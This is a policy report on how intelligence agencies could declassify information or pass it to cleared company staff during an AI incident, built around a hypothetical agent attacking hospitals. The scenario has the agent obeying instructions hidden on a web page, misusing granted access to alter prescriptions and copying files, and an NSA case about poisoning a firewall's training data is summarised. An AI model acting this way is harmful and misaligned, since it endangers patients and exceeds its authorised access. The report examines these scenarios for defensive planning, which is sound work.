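The law also protects companies from some lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share indicators with the government or one another. That protection has become unreliable. The law's original ten-year term ended on September 30, 2025, and the law lapsed during that fall's government shutdown and again early in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Congress has kept reviving it through temporary funding bills, the latest of which extends it through December 11, 2026.

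Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to include a ban on government pressure on social media companies over speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The House has passed a defense bill that would extend the law through 2035 and add definitions for AI, but the Senate hadn't begun debating its own version by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In early December, congressional negotiators were discussing another temporary funding bill, lasting into late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). Whether that bill will also extend the information-sharing law is unconfirmed.

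Agencies can still write tear-lines if the law lapses again. CISA told its auditors in 2025 that it had no near-term plans to end Automated Indicator Sharing, even if the law lapsed. The greater risk is that companies will send the government less information. Industry groups told House leaders in July that the Treasury's AI clearinghouse, now named Gold Eagle, depends on the law's protections.

It is also unclear how well the law covers AI. Michael Daniel, the former White House cybersecurity coordinator, now leads an alliance of companies that share threat information. He told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but that Congress should add terms for problems such as distillation attacks, in which somebody copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. An agent that breaks into a hospital with stolen passwords looks enough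 like a hacker to fit the current law. But the law may not cover an agent that changes prescriptions using access the hospital gave it, and the developer's lawyers might want to know whether it does before the company shares the logs.

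## When should intelligence be declassified during an incident?

An agency should declassify intelligence during an incident when a warning would prevent more harm than the release is likely to cause. A tear-line report often makes the choice easier, but if it leaves out a fact that hospitals need, someone still has to decide whether to release that fact. No public record shows how officials have made this decision in an AI incident, so the best evidence comes from intelligence governments released before the wars in Iraq and Ukraine.

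### Who may declassify

*Executive Order 13526, Classified National Security Information* (Information Security Oversight Office, 2009) gives the power to declassify information first to the official who classified it. That official's successor or supervisor may also declassify it, as may anyone the agency head has authorized in writing. An analyst who finds the stolen hospital passwords in an intercepted message usually can't release them on her own.

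The Director of National Intelligence has a broader power to declassify information about intelligence sources, methods or activities, or to order an intelligence agency to do so. The order requires him to consult the head of the agency that produced the information, but he does not need their agreement. Clayton, the current director, could therefore release an NSA intercept over the NSA's objections. The president can declassify documents from any executive agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025).

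Several agencies often have a stake in the same document. Suppose a report on the hospital attacks combines an NSA intercept, an FBI informant's account and a tip from British intelligence. The NSA can release its own part but not the FBI's, and publishing the tip without asking the British could lead them to withhold future ones. Officials can cut whatever somebody objects to, or take the dispute to Clayton or the White House. Cutting is faster but may remove information that hospitals need.

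### When the public interest outweighs the damage

An agency must declassify information as soon as it no longer meets the standards for classification. The intercept in the hospital example still meets them because releasing it could expose the source. Under the order, such information is presumed to need continued protection, but officials should declassify it in "some exceptional cases" in which the public interest in disclosure outweighs the need for secrecy.

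The head of the agency that would lose the source, or the senior official who oversees classification there, decides whether the hospitals' safety matters more than keeping the source. The order doesn't define "public interest" and gives outsiders no right to have a court review the decision.

### Routine review

Most declassification happens long after anyone could use the information to stop an attack. Unless the official who classifies a document can choose an earlier date, it normally stays secret for 10 years, and it can stay secret for 25. Records of historical value are declassified automatically after 25 years, with exceptions. When such a record contains another agency's secrets, that agency may have one to three years to decide whether to declassify its part.

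In 2009 President Obama told agencies to make a backlog of 400 million pages public by the end of 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*. Pfaff and Ripley gave the same figure for the backlog in 2024, citing articles from 2019 and 2020. Either the agencies made little progress or people kept repeating an old number.

Any US citizen, permanent resident or organization can ask an agency to review a particular document for declassification. The request must describe the document well enough for staff to find it, which is hard for a hospital that doesn't know the document exists. As with freedom of information requests, the Super Intelligence Force's own papers may be exempt.

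Congress has a faster route. The House or Senate intelligence committee can vote to disclose classified information in the public interest. The president then has five days to object, and if he does, the committee can refer the matter to its full chamber. Even that would be slow if an AI agent were entering new hospitals every day.

### Ukraine, 2021 and 2022

In autumn 2021, US intelligence agencies warned that Russia might invade Ukraine. Avril Haines, then the Director of National Intelligence, briefed NATO ambassadors in mid-November, but French and German officials doubted the warning and asked for more proof. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a study published by the US Army War College, describes how the US government then decided to make some of the intelligence public.

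President Biden himself decided to declassify the intelligence. A team from several agencies chose items that might disrupt Russia's plans or its propaganda and sent them to the intelligence agencies. Experts there marked what the team could use but refused to reveal how they had obtained any of it. The agencies were reluctant to publish some of their most sensitive information, but the White House argued that exposing the plans early might deny President Putin an excuse to invade.

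The first release, to the Washington Post on December 3, 2021, included a declassified document and a map with satellite photographs. It warned of a Russian attack on Ukraine from several directions early in 2022, with as many as 175,000 troops. The photographs came from commercial satellites, according to NIDS, a Japanese defense research institute, so they revealed nothing about American spy satellites. According to RUSI's *To Brief, Or Not to Brief*, Britain's foreign secretary announced in January that Russia was plotting to install a friendly leader in Kyiv and named a likely candidate.

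Most of the later releases contained less evidence. *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War* (Dylan and Maguire, 2022) describes them as mainly official statements that gave conclusions without the underlying reports. When a State Department spokesman described an alleged Russian plan to fake a pretext for war, a reporter asked where the declassified information was. The spokesman said he had just delivered it, and the reporter objected that he had instead made "a series of allegations."

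The releases probably helped unite allies. After a month of briefings, the doubters agreed to start planning for a Russian invasion, though they still disagreed with the analysis. Germany's chancellor went from talking about a new start with Moscow to warning of serious consequences, although Dylan and Maguire note that the intelligence was only one of several pressures on him. The releases also prepared people for Russian excuses. A person familiar with the planning told Stars and Stripes (2022) that the aim was less to make people believe the warnings than to make them skeptical when staged provocations began.

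Companies also used the warnings, which makes this the part of the story most like an AI incident. They planned evacuation routes, lined up other suppliers and worked together on cyber defenses, according to business leaders cited by Pfaff and Ripley.

The releases didn't stop the invasion, which began on February 24, 2022. Dylan and Maguire ask whether the publicity made it harder for Putin to back down without losing face. The warnings also didn't persuade everybody. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, thought the ones he received in private were too vague, and he worried about causing an economic panic. NBC Bay Area reported that France's military intelligence agency failed to anticipate the war and that its chief lost his job soon afterward. A hospital could also ignore a warning because it found the warning too vague or feared causing a panic.

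It is not publicly known whether the United States lost any sources because of the releases. Jones warns that every release identifies a person or organization that the government is spying on, however carefully officials check the text. The damage can last a long time. In 1927 the British prime minister quoted decrypted Soviet telegrams in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The Soviet government changed its codes, and for the next two decades British codebreakers could read far fewer of its most sensitive diplomatic messages. An adversary may also exploit what it learns. John McLaughlin, a former deputy director of the CIA, told The Cipher Brief that another country had once used declassified intelligence to help deceive the United States.

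Jones relies heavily on press interviews with the officials who made these decisions, and those officials have good reason to remember the decisions as successful. They also had months to prepare and could point to tanks that commercial satellites could also photograph. Officials dealing with an AI agent might have only a day to prepare and no physical evidence that others could photograph.

### Iraq, 2002 and 2003

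Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US and British governments published dossiers of intelligence on Saddam Hussein's supposed weapons of mass destruction to win support for the war. The US government also claimed that he had links to al-Qaeda. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case to the UN Security Council with the director of the CIA sitting behind him. After the invasion, investigators found no stockpiles of such weapons.

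The secret assessments were wrong, but less certain than the public versions. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the unclassified American paper had dropped phrases such as "we judge" and so presented opinions as facts. Lord Butler's inquiry found that the British government's dossier had left out warnings about how thin the evidence was. Readers who knew of the analysts' doubts could have given the claims less weight.

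The British releases on Ukraine were more careful. Many used phrases such as "highly likely", which British analysts choose from a standard scale of probability. The same practice would help in an AI incident. A hospital might disconnect its billing system if an attack were highly likely but only check its logs if one were merely possible.

### Releasing only what helps

Officials can mislead people without publishing anything false. Suppose an agency has two secret reports on the hospital attacks. One says a foreign group sold the passwords. The other says a federal office learned of the theft three weeks earlier and did nothing. If officials released only the first, the announcement would be true, but the public would blame only the foreign group.

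The ban on using classification to hide mistakes is hard to enforce when outsiders don't know the second report exists, and that report may also contain a genuine source the agency needs to protect. The Ukraine case doesn't resolve this problem, because the government's warnings proved right. On the day of a release, someone without access to the secret reports would have had trouble telling an honest selection from a slanted one.

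Pfaff and Ripley recommend releasing judgments in which analysts have high confidence, along with any important caveats. That standard would have helped with Iraq, but it could be too strict for an emergency. Hospitals that can protect themselves cheaply may want to hear about a moderately likely attack, provided the warning states the uncertainty clearly.

Outsiders can also check released intelligence against other evidence. In 2022 independent researchers used videos and satellite images to quickly expose forged Russian evidence. Hospitals could similarly check a warning about an AI agent against their own records. The agency could also let an official with no stake in the policy compare the release with everything it left out, including contrary evidence.

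Brian Murphy, a former Homeland Security intelligence official, has proposed a center that would use intelligence to warn Americans about foreign disinformation. Dylan and Maguire caution that government campaigns to influence people at home carry legal, ethical and political risks. Releasing intelligence to tell hospitals which accounts to disable raises far fewer of these concerns than releasing it to tell voters whom to blame.

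### A simple decision rule

Officials could compare the harm from waiting with the expected loss from releasing the information now. If each day of delay costs *D*, the chance of losing the source is *p*, and the source is worth *S*, then a hold of *t* days is worthwhile only if

*D* × *t* < *p* × *S*

This assumes that the agency is running an operation against the criminals and that releasing the information after the operation ends would no longer endanger the source.

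In the hospital example, suppose, with invented values, that an early release would warn four hospitals a day in time to act. Half of them would do so, each avoiding $2 million of harm, so a day's delay costs $4 million. Releasing the information now carries a 5% chance of losing a source worth $100 million, an expected loss of $5 million.

| Choice | Expected loss from exposing the source | Harm from waiting | Total |
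|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | $5 million | $0 | $5 million |
| Hold for one day | $0 | $4 million | $4 million |
| Hold for five days | $0 | $20 million | $20 million |
| Sanitize and release now | $1 million | $0 | $1 million |

The agency should wait if the operation will end within a day, but not if it will take five days. The break-even point is 30 hours. In the last row, removing details that point to the source cuts the risk to 1%, which makes immediate release the best choice.

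Sanitizing works this well only if hospitals can still use the warning. Suppose the official cuts so much that only one hospital in ten acts on it, and the full version follows a day later. The sanitized warning then prevents $800,000 of harm instead of $4 million. The remaining $3.2 million of harm plus the $1 million risk to the source is $4.2 million, slightly worse than saying nothing for a day.

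The agency also has to estimate when the operation will end. If the operation has an even chance of ending each day, it will last two days on average, at an expected cost of $8 million, so the agency should release the information now. An official who expects it to end tomorrow will choose to wait. If she makes the same mistake five mornings in a row, each one-day delay will seem sensible, but together they will cost $20 million.

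### What the rule leaves out

Small changes in these uncertain values can reverse the answer. If the source were worth $75 million instead of $100 million, the expected loss would be $3.75 million and even a one-day hold would be a mistake. Nobody can price a source that precisely, so officials should try a range of values and treat the case as close if the answer changes within that range.

Even a small chance of a very large harm can outweigh everything else. A 1-in-10,000 chance each day of a $100 billion disaster adds $10 million to the expected daily cost of waiting, more than all the ordinary harm in the example. That chance is almost impossible to estimate, and it could also favor secrecy if the source is the one most likely to warn of such a disaster. Dollar figures are also a poor way to compare a patient's death with the loss of an intercept.

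The rule also leaves out any harm a warning might do to the people who receive it. If a public notice let copycats break into three more hospitals, it would cause $6 million of harm. Adding the sanitized version's $1 million risk brings the cost of publication to $7 million. A one-day hold would then again be better than publishing, though a five-day hold would still be much worse. The agency might do better to contact hospitals directly, though it could miss some.

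The most awkward omission is that the agency supplies the estimates. It bears the loss of a source but not the harm that waiting does to the hospitals. If it put the chance of exposure at 20% instead of 5%, the expected loss would rise to $20 million and a five-day hold would break even. The agency could arrive at 20% without lying, because people who have spent years recruiting a source naturally worry about losing it, and few outsiders know enough to argue with them.

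Release is also harder to undo than delay. An agency may reclassify released information only under strict conditions, including that it can reasonably recover the information. Recovery is practically impossible once a warning is online. This is a reason to wait when new facts will arrive within hours, but a weaker one when the agent is destroying patient records that nobody can restore.

### Deadlines and outside review

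A deadline would stop a one-day hold from turning into a five-day one. The official who approves a hold would have to write down when it ends and why, and a more senior official would have to approve any extension. In the hospital example, the first deadline should come before the 30-hour break-even point.

Under the classification order's routine review, if an agency doesn't decide in time about its part of another agency's historical record, that part is automatically declassified. Using the same rule in emergencies, with deadlines of hours instead of years, would be dangerous because an agency could lose a source if an official missed a message overnight. It would be safer to send the decision to Clayton or his deputy, who can order the release, when an agency misses the deadline.

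Different incidents need different deadlines for declassification. A one-hour deadline makes sense if an agent is changing prescriptions, but not if it has sent a few strange emails. There is no agreed way to rank incidents by severity yet. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises companies to score the severity of control incidents, but lists severity scores among the areas for future work.

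Another answer is to make warning the default. Pfaff and Ripley cite a RAND commentary that proposed extending the intelligence agencies' duty to warn to cyberattacks and other nonviolent threats to companies. An agency would then have to justify withholding a warning, whereas now someone has to justify releasing the intelligence. A duty that broad would need a threshold for how serious and specific a threat must be to trigger it.

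Existing outside reviewers have little power over this decision. The director of the Information Security Oversight Office can require an agency to declassify information that it classified in violation of the order. But the intercept in the hospital example is properly classified, so the director couldn't order its release just because he would weigh the harms differently. Even when he can order declassification, the agency can appeal to the president, and the information stays secret during the appeal.

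An emergency reviewer would need a clearance, access to the relevant compartment, and no responsibility for the source. An official from a health agency could check the estimate of harm to hospitals, and an intelligence officer from a different agency could question the risk to the source. They would have to be on call, because finding and briefing them during the incident could take longer than the hold. Clayton could settle a disagreement, but he isn't neutral, because he answers for both the intelligence agencies and the AI task force.

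Review after the incident could be slower and more thorough. If agencies recorded their estimates for each release, reviewers could compare them with what happened. An agency that predicted a 20% chance of losing a source in each of fifty releases, but lost only one, would deserve less deference next time. The comparison would be rough, because a source can go silent for many reasons and the agency may never learn which.

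## Can cleared company staff and emergency access close the gap?

Clearing company staff closes only part of the gap, because the company still has to make a repair that uncleared people will see. If an agency decides it can't release a fact in time, it can give the fact to a cleared liaison, who receives classified information for the company. The liaison then has to get the repair made without passing the fact on. In some emergencies, an agency may also tell people who have no clearance.

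### How a company gets cleared

A company can't simply apply for access. A federal agency, or a contractor that already has access, must sponsor it and explain which work requires classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency runs the process for the Pentagon and more than 30 other agencies. In outline, it works like this:

1. The sponsor submits a request that states the level of access the company needs.
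2. The company discloses its owners, foreign investors and foreign debts. If foreigners could influence its decisions, it must first agree to protections, such as putting cleared US citizens on its board.
3. The company appoints a senior manager, a security officer and an official who watches for threats from insiders. They all need clearances.
4. The government grants a facility clearance, a finding that the company as an organization may have access to classified information up to a stated level.
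5. The company puts forward the employees who need access for the work, and the government investigates each of them, which usually takes months.

A company with a facility clearance needs separate approval to store classified documents in its building, and each computer system that will hold them needs its own approval. Without these approvals, the company can still send cleared employees to read documents at a government office.

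The DHS program for infrastructure companies is a shorter route because the department can sponsor one person without clearing the whole company. That person usually has to read the material on government premises, which may be far from the engineers and their logs.

### The liaison who can't explain

Suppose the developer in the running example has one cleared employee, its deputy head of security. The agency calls her to a secure room and gives her the address of the web page where the foreign group hid its instructions. She memorizes it and drives back to the office, where she runs into one obstacle after another:

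1. An engineer asks her which page to block. She can't tell him, because he has no clearance.
2. She can't type the address into the company's ordinary network, whether to search the logs or to block the page. A second engineer also has to approve changes to the list of blocked sites, so he would see it.
3. She could suggest that somebody look at what the agent read on Tuesday. But if she chose Tuesday because of the briefing, the hint would reveal part of the secret.
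4. She asks the agency for a version she can share. While the originator considers the request, the agent keeps copying files.

Even if the engineers find the page by themselves, she can't confirm that it's the right one.

The cleared liaison can still switch the agent off without giving a reason, if she has the authority. She can also tell the agency that the company has complete logs and needs only the address, which is much easier to approve than a request for the whole report. The choice of liaison matters because a cleared executive can order a shutdown but may not know which detail the engineers need, while a cleared engineer would know that but may lack the authority to order a shutdown.

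### Wording approved in advance

The agency and the company could agree on most of a warning before an incident. For example, the agency might approve a form that tells engineers to block an address, search the logs for earlier visits, and report whether they found any. During an incident, the originator would only have to decide whether to release the address. If it agreed, the liaison could take the completed form out of the secure room and give it to any engineer.

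This could reduce a day of drafting and review to an hour or less, though no agency appears to have published a test of it with an AI developer. It works best for familiar problems, such as a malicious address or a stolen password. It would help much less with an AI fault that takes a sequence of events to describe. The originator could still refuse to fill in the blank.

### Instructions without the reason

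The agency could instead tell the company what to do and leave out why, much as with a software patch.

The NSA already offers defense contractors a free service that blocks connections to malicious internet domains. When a computer looks up a website's address, a service like this checks the domain against a list and blocks the connection if it finds a match. The contractor doesn't need to receive the whole list, so if the malicious page's domain were on it, a company would learn that the domain was suspect only when one of its agents tried to visit. The NSA doesn't specify in its description whether the list includes classified intelligence, so this use is possible but not documented.

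The service blocks whole domains, so it couldn't block one bad page on a popular website without blocking the rest of the site. An agent that used a different lookup service would also get around it.

Engineers who don't know the reason for an instruction can't easily tell whether they have carried it out properly. If the agency told them to disable an AI agent's web browser, they might leave another tool enabled that could open the same page. They also couldn't judge whether the danger justified shutting down a service that customers depend on. An unexplained instruction might get no more attention than the unexplained election alerts of 2016.

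### A small cleared repair team

A company could also have several people cleared before an incident, including someone who knows the model, someone who runs its computer systems, and a manager who can approve emergency changes. If they had a copy of the agent on a classified network, they could reproduce the fault, design a repair, and bring out only the repair. Somebody would have to install that copy in advance and keep it up to date.

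Uncleared colleagues would still see the finished repair. If it were a filter containing the secret address, the team would need permission to use it on the company's network. A more general repair, such as stopping the agent from following instructions on any web page, would reveal much less and might also protect the agent from other malicious pages.

The team doesn't have to be large. The table uses made-up percentages. It assumes that each member has a 50% chance of answering a call within an hour and a 1% chance of eventually leaking the secret, and that these chances are independent.

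| Team size | Chance that somebody answers within an hour | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 3 | 88% | 3% |
| 5 | 97% | 5% |
| 50 | Nearly 100% | 39% |

On these numbers, going from one person to five greatly improves availability, while going from five to 50 mostly adds risk. Real teams would be available somewhat less often, because colleagues tend to be away on the same holidays.

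The main obstacle is the rule that people must need access before the government will clear them. A standing contract could create that need. LawAI suggests "zero-hour" arrangements, in which the government keeps outside experts on retainer so it can call on them immediately. It also recommends that agencies accept one another's clearance decisions, which would make it easier for an engineer with a Pentagon clearance to work with DHS.

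A small cleared team is probably the best of these remedies for a complicated AI fault. For a simple address or password, an approved form would be cheaper and could reach far more companies.

### The NSA's centers

The NSA opened its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center in 2020 to work with companies, and added an AI Security Center to it in late 2023. The AI center is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, and its web page still listed it as part of the Collaboration Center in November 2026.

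The main job of the NSA's AI Security Center is to protect national security systems and defense contractors. *AI Collaboration & Partnership* (2025), an issue of the agency's technical journal, *The Next Wave*, describes the exchange the agency wants with its partners. Companies and universities share how they build and run models and report suspicious activity they have noticed. The NSA tells them which protections to apply, often based on classified intelligence. The center also holds meetings where partners discuss threats such as poisoned training data, leaked information and models that fail while in use.

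The journal illustrates the process with a fictional case set in 2027. A foreign hacking group obtains a copy of an AI-equipped firewall that protects a US military base. The firewall regularly retrains on the traffic it handles, so the hackers feed it slightly odd but harmless traffic until it learns to accept an attack. Intercepted intelligence identifies the product. A cleared employee of the manufacturer joins the NSA's team, which reproduces the attack within days and finds a way to remove the poisoned data. The manufacturer turns the fix into a software update before the hackers strike.

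The story illustrates how a repair can be shared outside the secure room without the intelligence behind it. But it leaves out the hardest part, which is what the cleared employee told the colleagues who had to write the update. The manufacturer was also already a partner and had somebody with a clearance, and the hackers took weeks. A hospital that had to stop an out-of-control agent the same afternoon might have none of these advantages.

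ExecutiveGov's *NSA celebrates first anniversary of cyber collaboration center* reported that the NSA's Collaboration Center grew from 10 partners to more than 100 in a year. According to The Washington Times (2024), an NSA official told a 2024 conference that the agency had learned that hackers were targeting a partner's product, bought one of the devices to examine, and worked with four companies on countermeasures. This is evidence that the center can involve several companies in one problem, but it comes from the agency that runs the center, and there appears to be no independent public evaluation.

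The Collaboration Center's free security services are open to any company that has a Pentagon contract or access to nonpublic Pentagon information. Most hospitals and many small AI developers have neither.

### CISA's collaborative and its AI playbook

The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, or JCDC, is a CISA program in which companies, federal agencies and foreign governments plan for cyberattacks and share information about them. Participants can do much of this work without a security clearance.

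CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) explains how partners can voluntarily report attacks on AI systems and flaws in them. Its development included two exercises in 2024, with about 150 participants. The security company Protect AI contributed, and its security chief praised the playbook in CISA's announcement. No one appears to have published a measurement of whether the playbook has led to faster repairs.

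The playbook's checklist covers details that would help an engineer, including the model's name and version, the malicious prompt and the model's response, and the other systems the model could reach. It also includes whether the information came from a nonpublic source and how confident the sender is. CISA checks reports, removes identifying details, and may pass the results to companies, states and foreign partners.

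Risks to life, health and property are outside the playbook's scope, and companies are expected to handle them through their other procedures. A company could report to JCDC that an agent broke into a hospital's systems with stolen passwords, but it would need another route to report that the agent then changed patients' prescriptions. The legal protections come from the 2015 information-sharing law, so they might only partly cover a long account of how an agent reasoned.

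Partners mark what they share with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that tell recipients how far they may pass unclassified information:

| Label | Who may see it | If an agency released the malicious page's address |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the people in the conversation | The liaison couldn't tell the engineers |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need it | The engineers could block the page |
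| AMBER | The same people, plus clients who need it | The developer could also warn affected customers |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community | Other AI developers could block the page |
| CLEAR | Anyone | The developer could publish it |

The labels don't make classified information releasable, so an agency still needs to write a tear-line or declassify the address before sending it through the JCDC. But they could make that decision easier. An official reluctant to publish the address might agree to release it as AMBER+STRICT, which would let every engineer who needed it use it, regardless of clearance or citizenship. The labels are a convention rather than a law, however, and a recipient who ignores one is more likely to lose the sender's trust than to be prosecuted.

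It isn't clear how much of the JCDC is left. One firm's support contract expired in July 2025, and the number of its contractors in the program fell from more than 100 to 10, people familiar with the matter told Cybersecurity Dive. By February 2026, CISA as a whole had lost about a third of its staff and effectively closed the division that coordinated with businesses, states and foreign governments. CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same* found that organizations that once turned to CISA were looking elsewhere. In April the administration proposed eliminating 120 of the 145 positions in CISA's stakeholder engagement program, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Budget Request Targets Partnerships, Cuts Nearly 900 Jobs*.

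CISA has since started to rebuild. In late November the White House said the agency had added more than 200 people to important roles and expected over 400 more in the coming months. International Business Times UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* adds that about 250 prospective hires were waiting for clearances in September. No recent public account gives the JCDC's staffing, so a developer should find out who would respond to its report before relying on the playbook.

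### Britain's Industry 100

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, borrows staff from companies through a program called Industry 100. They work there part-time, sometimes only a day a month, while their employers keep paying them. They go through government vetting and help with work such as analyzing threats and writing guidance.

These secondments could improve a warning before it leaves the government. A secondee from an AI developer could point out that a draft omits the model version or gives advice that engineers couldn't follow. Like any other liaison, though, she may return to her company knowing things she can't tell her colleagues. Her employer might also learn about a competitor's failures, so the center has to be careful about which cases she sees.

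No public evaluation appears to show whether the secondments have sped up repairs. A useful test of this program, the NSA's centers and the JCDC would be to count the hours from when an agency learns a fact to when an uncleared engineer can act on it. The numbers of partners, meetings and published papers don't measure that delay.

### Emergency disclosure

Executive Order 13526 lets an agency head or designee disclose classified information to people who aren't eligible for it when necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. This includes reports that normally can't be shared further without the originating agency's permission. If the FBI held an NSA report with the information a hospital's engineers needed to stop an AI agent from shutting down ventilators, it could tell the engineers first and the NSA afterward.

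The order and its implementing rule set several conditions:

- The agency must disclose as little as possible, to as few people as possible.
- It should use the most secure method that is fast enough.
- It must tell recipients which facts are classified and how to protect them, and have them sign nondisclosure agreements.
- A government official should normally keep physical custody of any documents.
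- The agency must notify the originator within 72 hours if the emergency allows, and within 30 days at the latest.

Unlike the intelligence agencies' duty to warn, this provision doesn't require anyone to be targeting the victims, so it could cover an AI agent that endangered patients by accident. It also doesn't limit recipients to US citizens, although an agency's own procedures might.

But the provision only permits disclosure, so a hospital can't demand it, and an agency head unsure whether a threat is imminent may wait. An AI agent that steals money or copies files doesn't threaten anyone's life. Officials might argue that stopping it is part of defending the homeland, but the order doesn't define that phrase, and applying it to ordinary thefts would stretch its meaning considerably.

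The information also remains classified after disclosure. If the agency told three engineers, they couldn't tell a fourth or send the information to another hospital. They might also need special permission to put it on the company's network, which the agency should settle before the briefing. The power is most useful when a few people can make the whole repair themselves. When hundreds of hospitals need to act, declassifying one fact is much simpler than collecting hundreds of nondisclosure agreements.

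Agencies could prepare by designating an official on duty at night and giving that person a short list of questions to answer before disclosing anything. There appears to be no public count of how often agencies have used the provision, and no known case involving an AI incident.

### Who gets left out

Large companies can afford security officers and accredited rooms, and are more likely to have the government contracts that justify them. If the government warned mainly cleared companies, these firms would learn about dangers first. Customers might choose them for that reason, even if a smaller developer made a safer product.

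Clearances also make companies dependent on the agencies that sponsor them. A sponsor can end a contract or decide that a liaison no longer needs access, so a company that values its briefings might hesitate to complain publicly about a slow warning.

Most foreign staff can't get clearances, and a repair can depend on people in other countries. The people who maintain PHP, for example, are spread across many countries, and some are volunteers. The private embargo let them work on the PHP flaws regardless of nationality. If an agency had discovered and classified those flaws, clearing a few people at American companies would have left out many of those best able to fix the software.

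A government can reduce these disadvantages by first having the liaison help the agency work out which fact the engineers need. The agency could then release that fact to every affected developer at the same time. A company with no cleared staff would still hear later than the liaison, but it would get the same instructions as its larger competitors.

### When the secure network fails

All these arrangements rely on classified networks at some point, and those networks can fail. A defense official told the Associated Press that NSANet, the internal network NSA employees use to share classified information, was offline on November 17, 2026, after maintenance. The NSA acknowledged a "temporary degradation" but said its mission-critical capabilities remained fully operational (*Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

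Accounts differ on how complete the failure was. One source quoted in Matishak (2026), *NSA Net, agency's classified internal network, faces unspecified disruptions*, described the service as intermittent, and another said it had been unstable for weeks. Officials staggered arrivals at headquarters so that tens of thousands of people wouldn't all log in at once. The next day, the agency told nonessential day-shift staff to stay away unless their supervisors called them in. At an NSA site in Georgia, staff couldn't use the network to reach colleagues in the Middle East, according to CNN reporting relayed by Hindustan Times' *NSA outage disrupts US intelligence facility supporting Middle East operations*. The Georgia staff had backup channels, and two sources told The Record that the site's intelligence operations didn't suffer.

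The disruption lasted three days. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) traced it to maintenance involving PHP, and Clayton said that some systems hadn't come back as expected after patching. Officials denied that it was a cyberattack. The patches were for the flaws that researchers had found with AI tools over the summer, so repairing one widespread weakness had interrupted the network that agencies might need to warn people about another.

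No published account connects the outage with a delayed warning about an AI incident, but an outage could cause such a delay. An analyst might know the malicious page's address but be unable to send it to the official who approves releases. That official might also be at home if the agency had deemed the job nonessential. The NSA's backups could keep intelligence collection running throughout, even if nobody could approve a one-sentence warning to a hospital.

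Moving the conversation to ordinary email would be risky, because an adversary who could read the emails might learn both the secret and the plan for responding to it. Business Today reported that hackers had reached an unclassified intelligence system that same month and that the FBI had disclosed two intrusions of its own.

Clayton has said more outages could occur as agencies upgrade their systems, so they should practice working without the network. An official could carry a document to the liaison or brief her in person. The agency could keep printed copies of the approved forms and a current list of phone numbers, and treat the people who approve releases as essential staff. Once an official had cleared the address for release, anyone could read it to the hospital over an ordinary phone.
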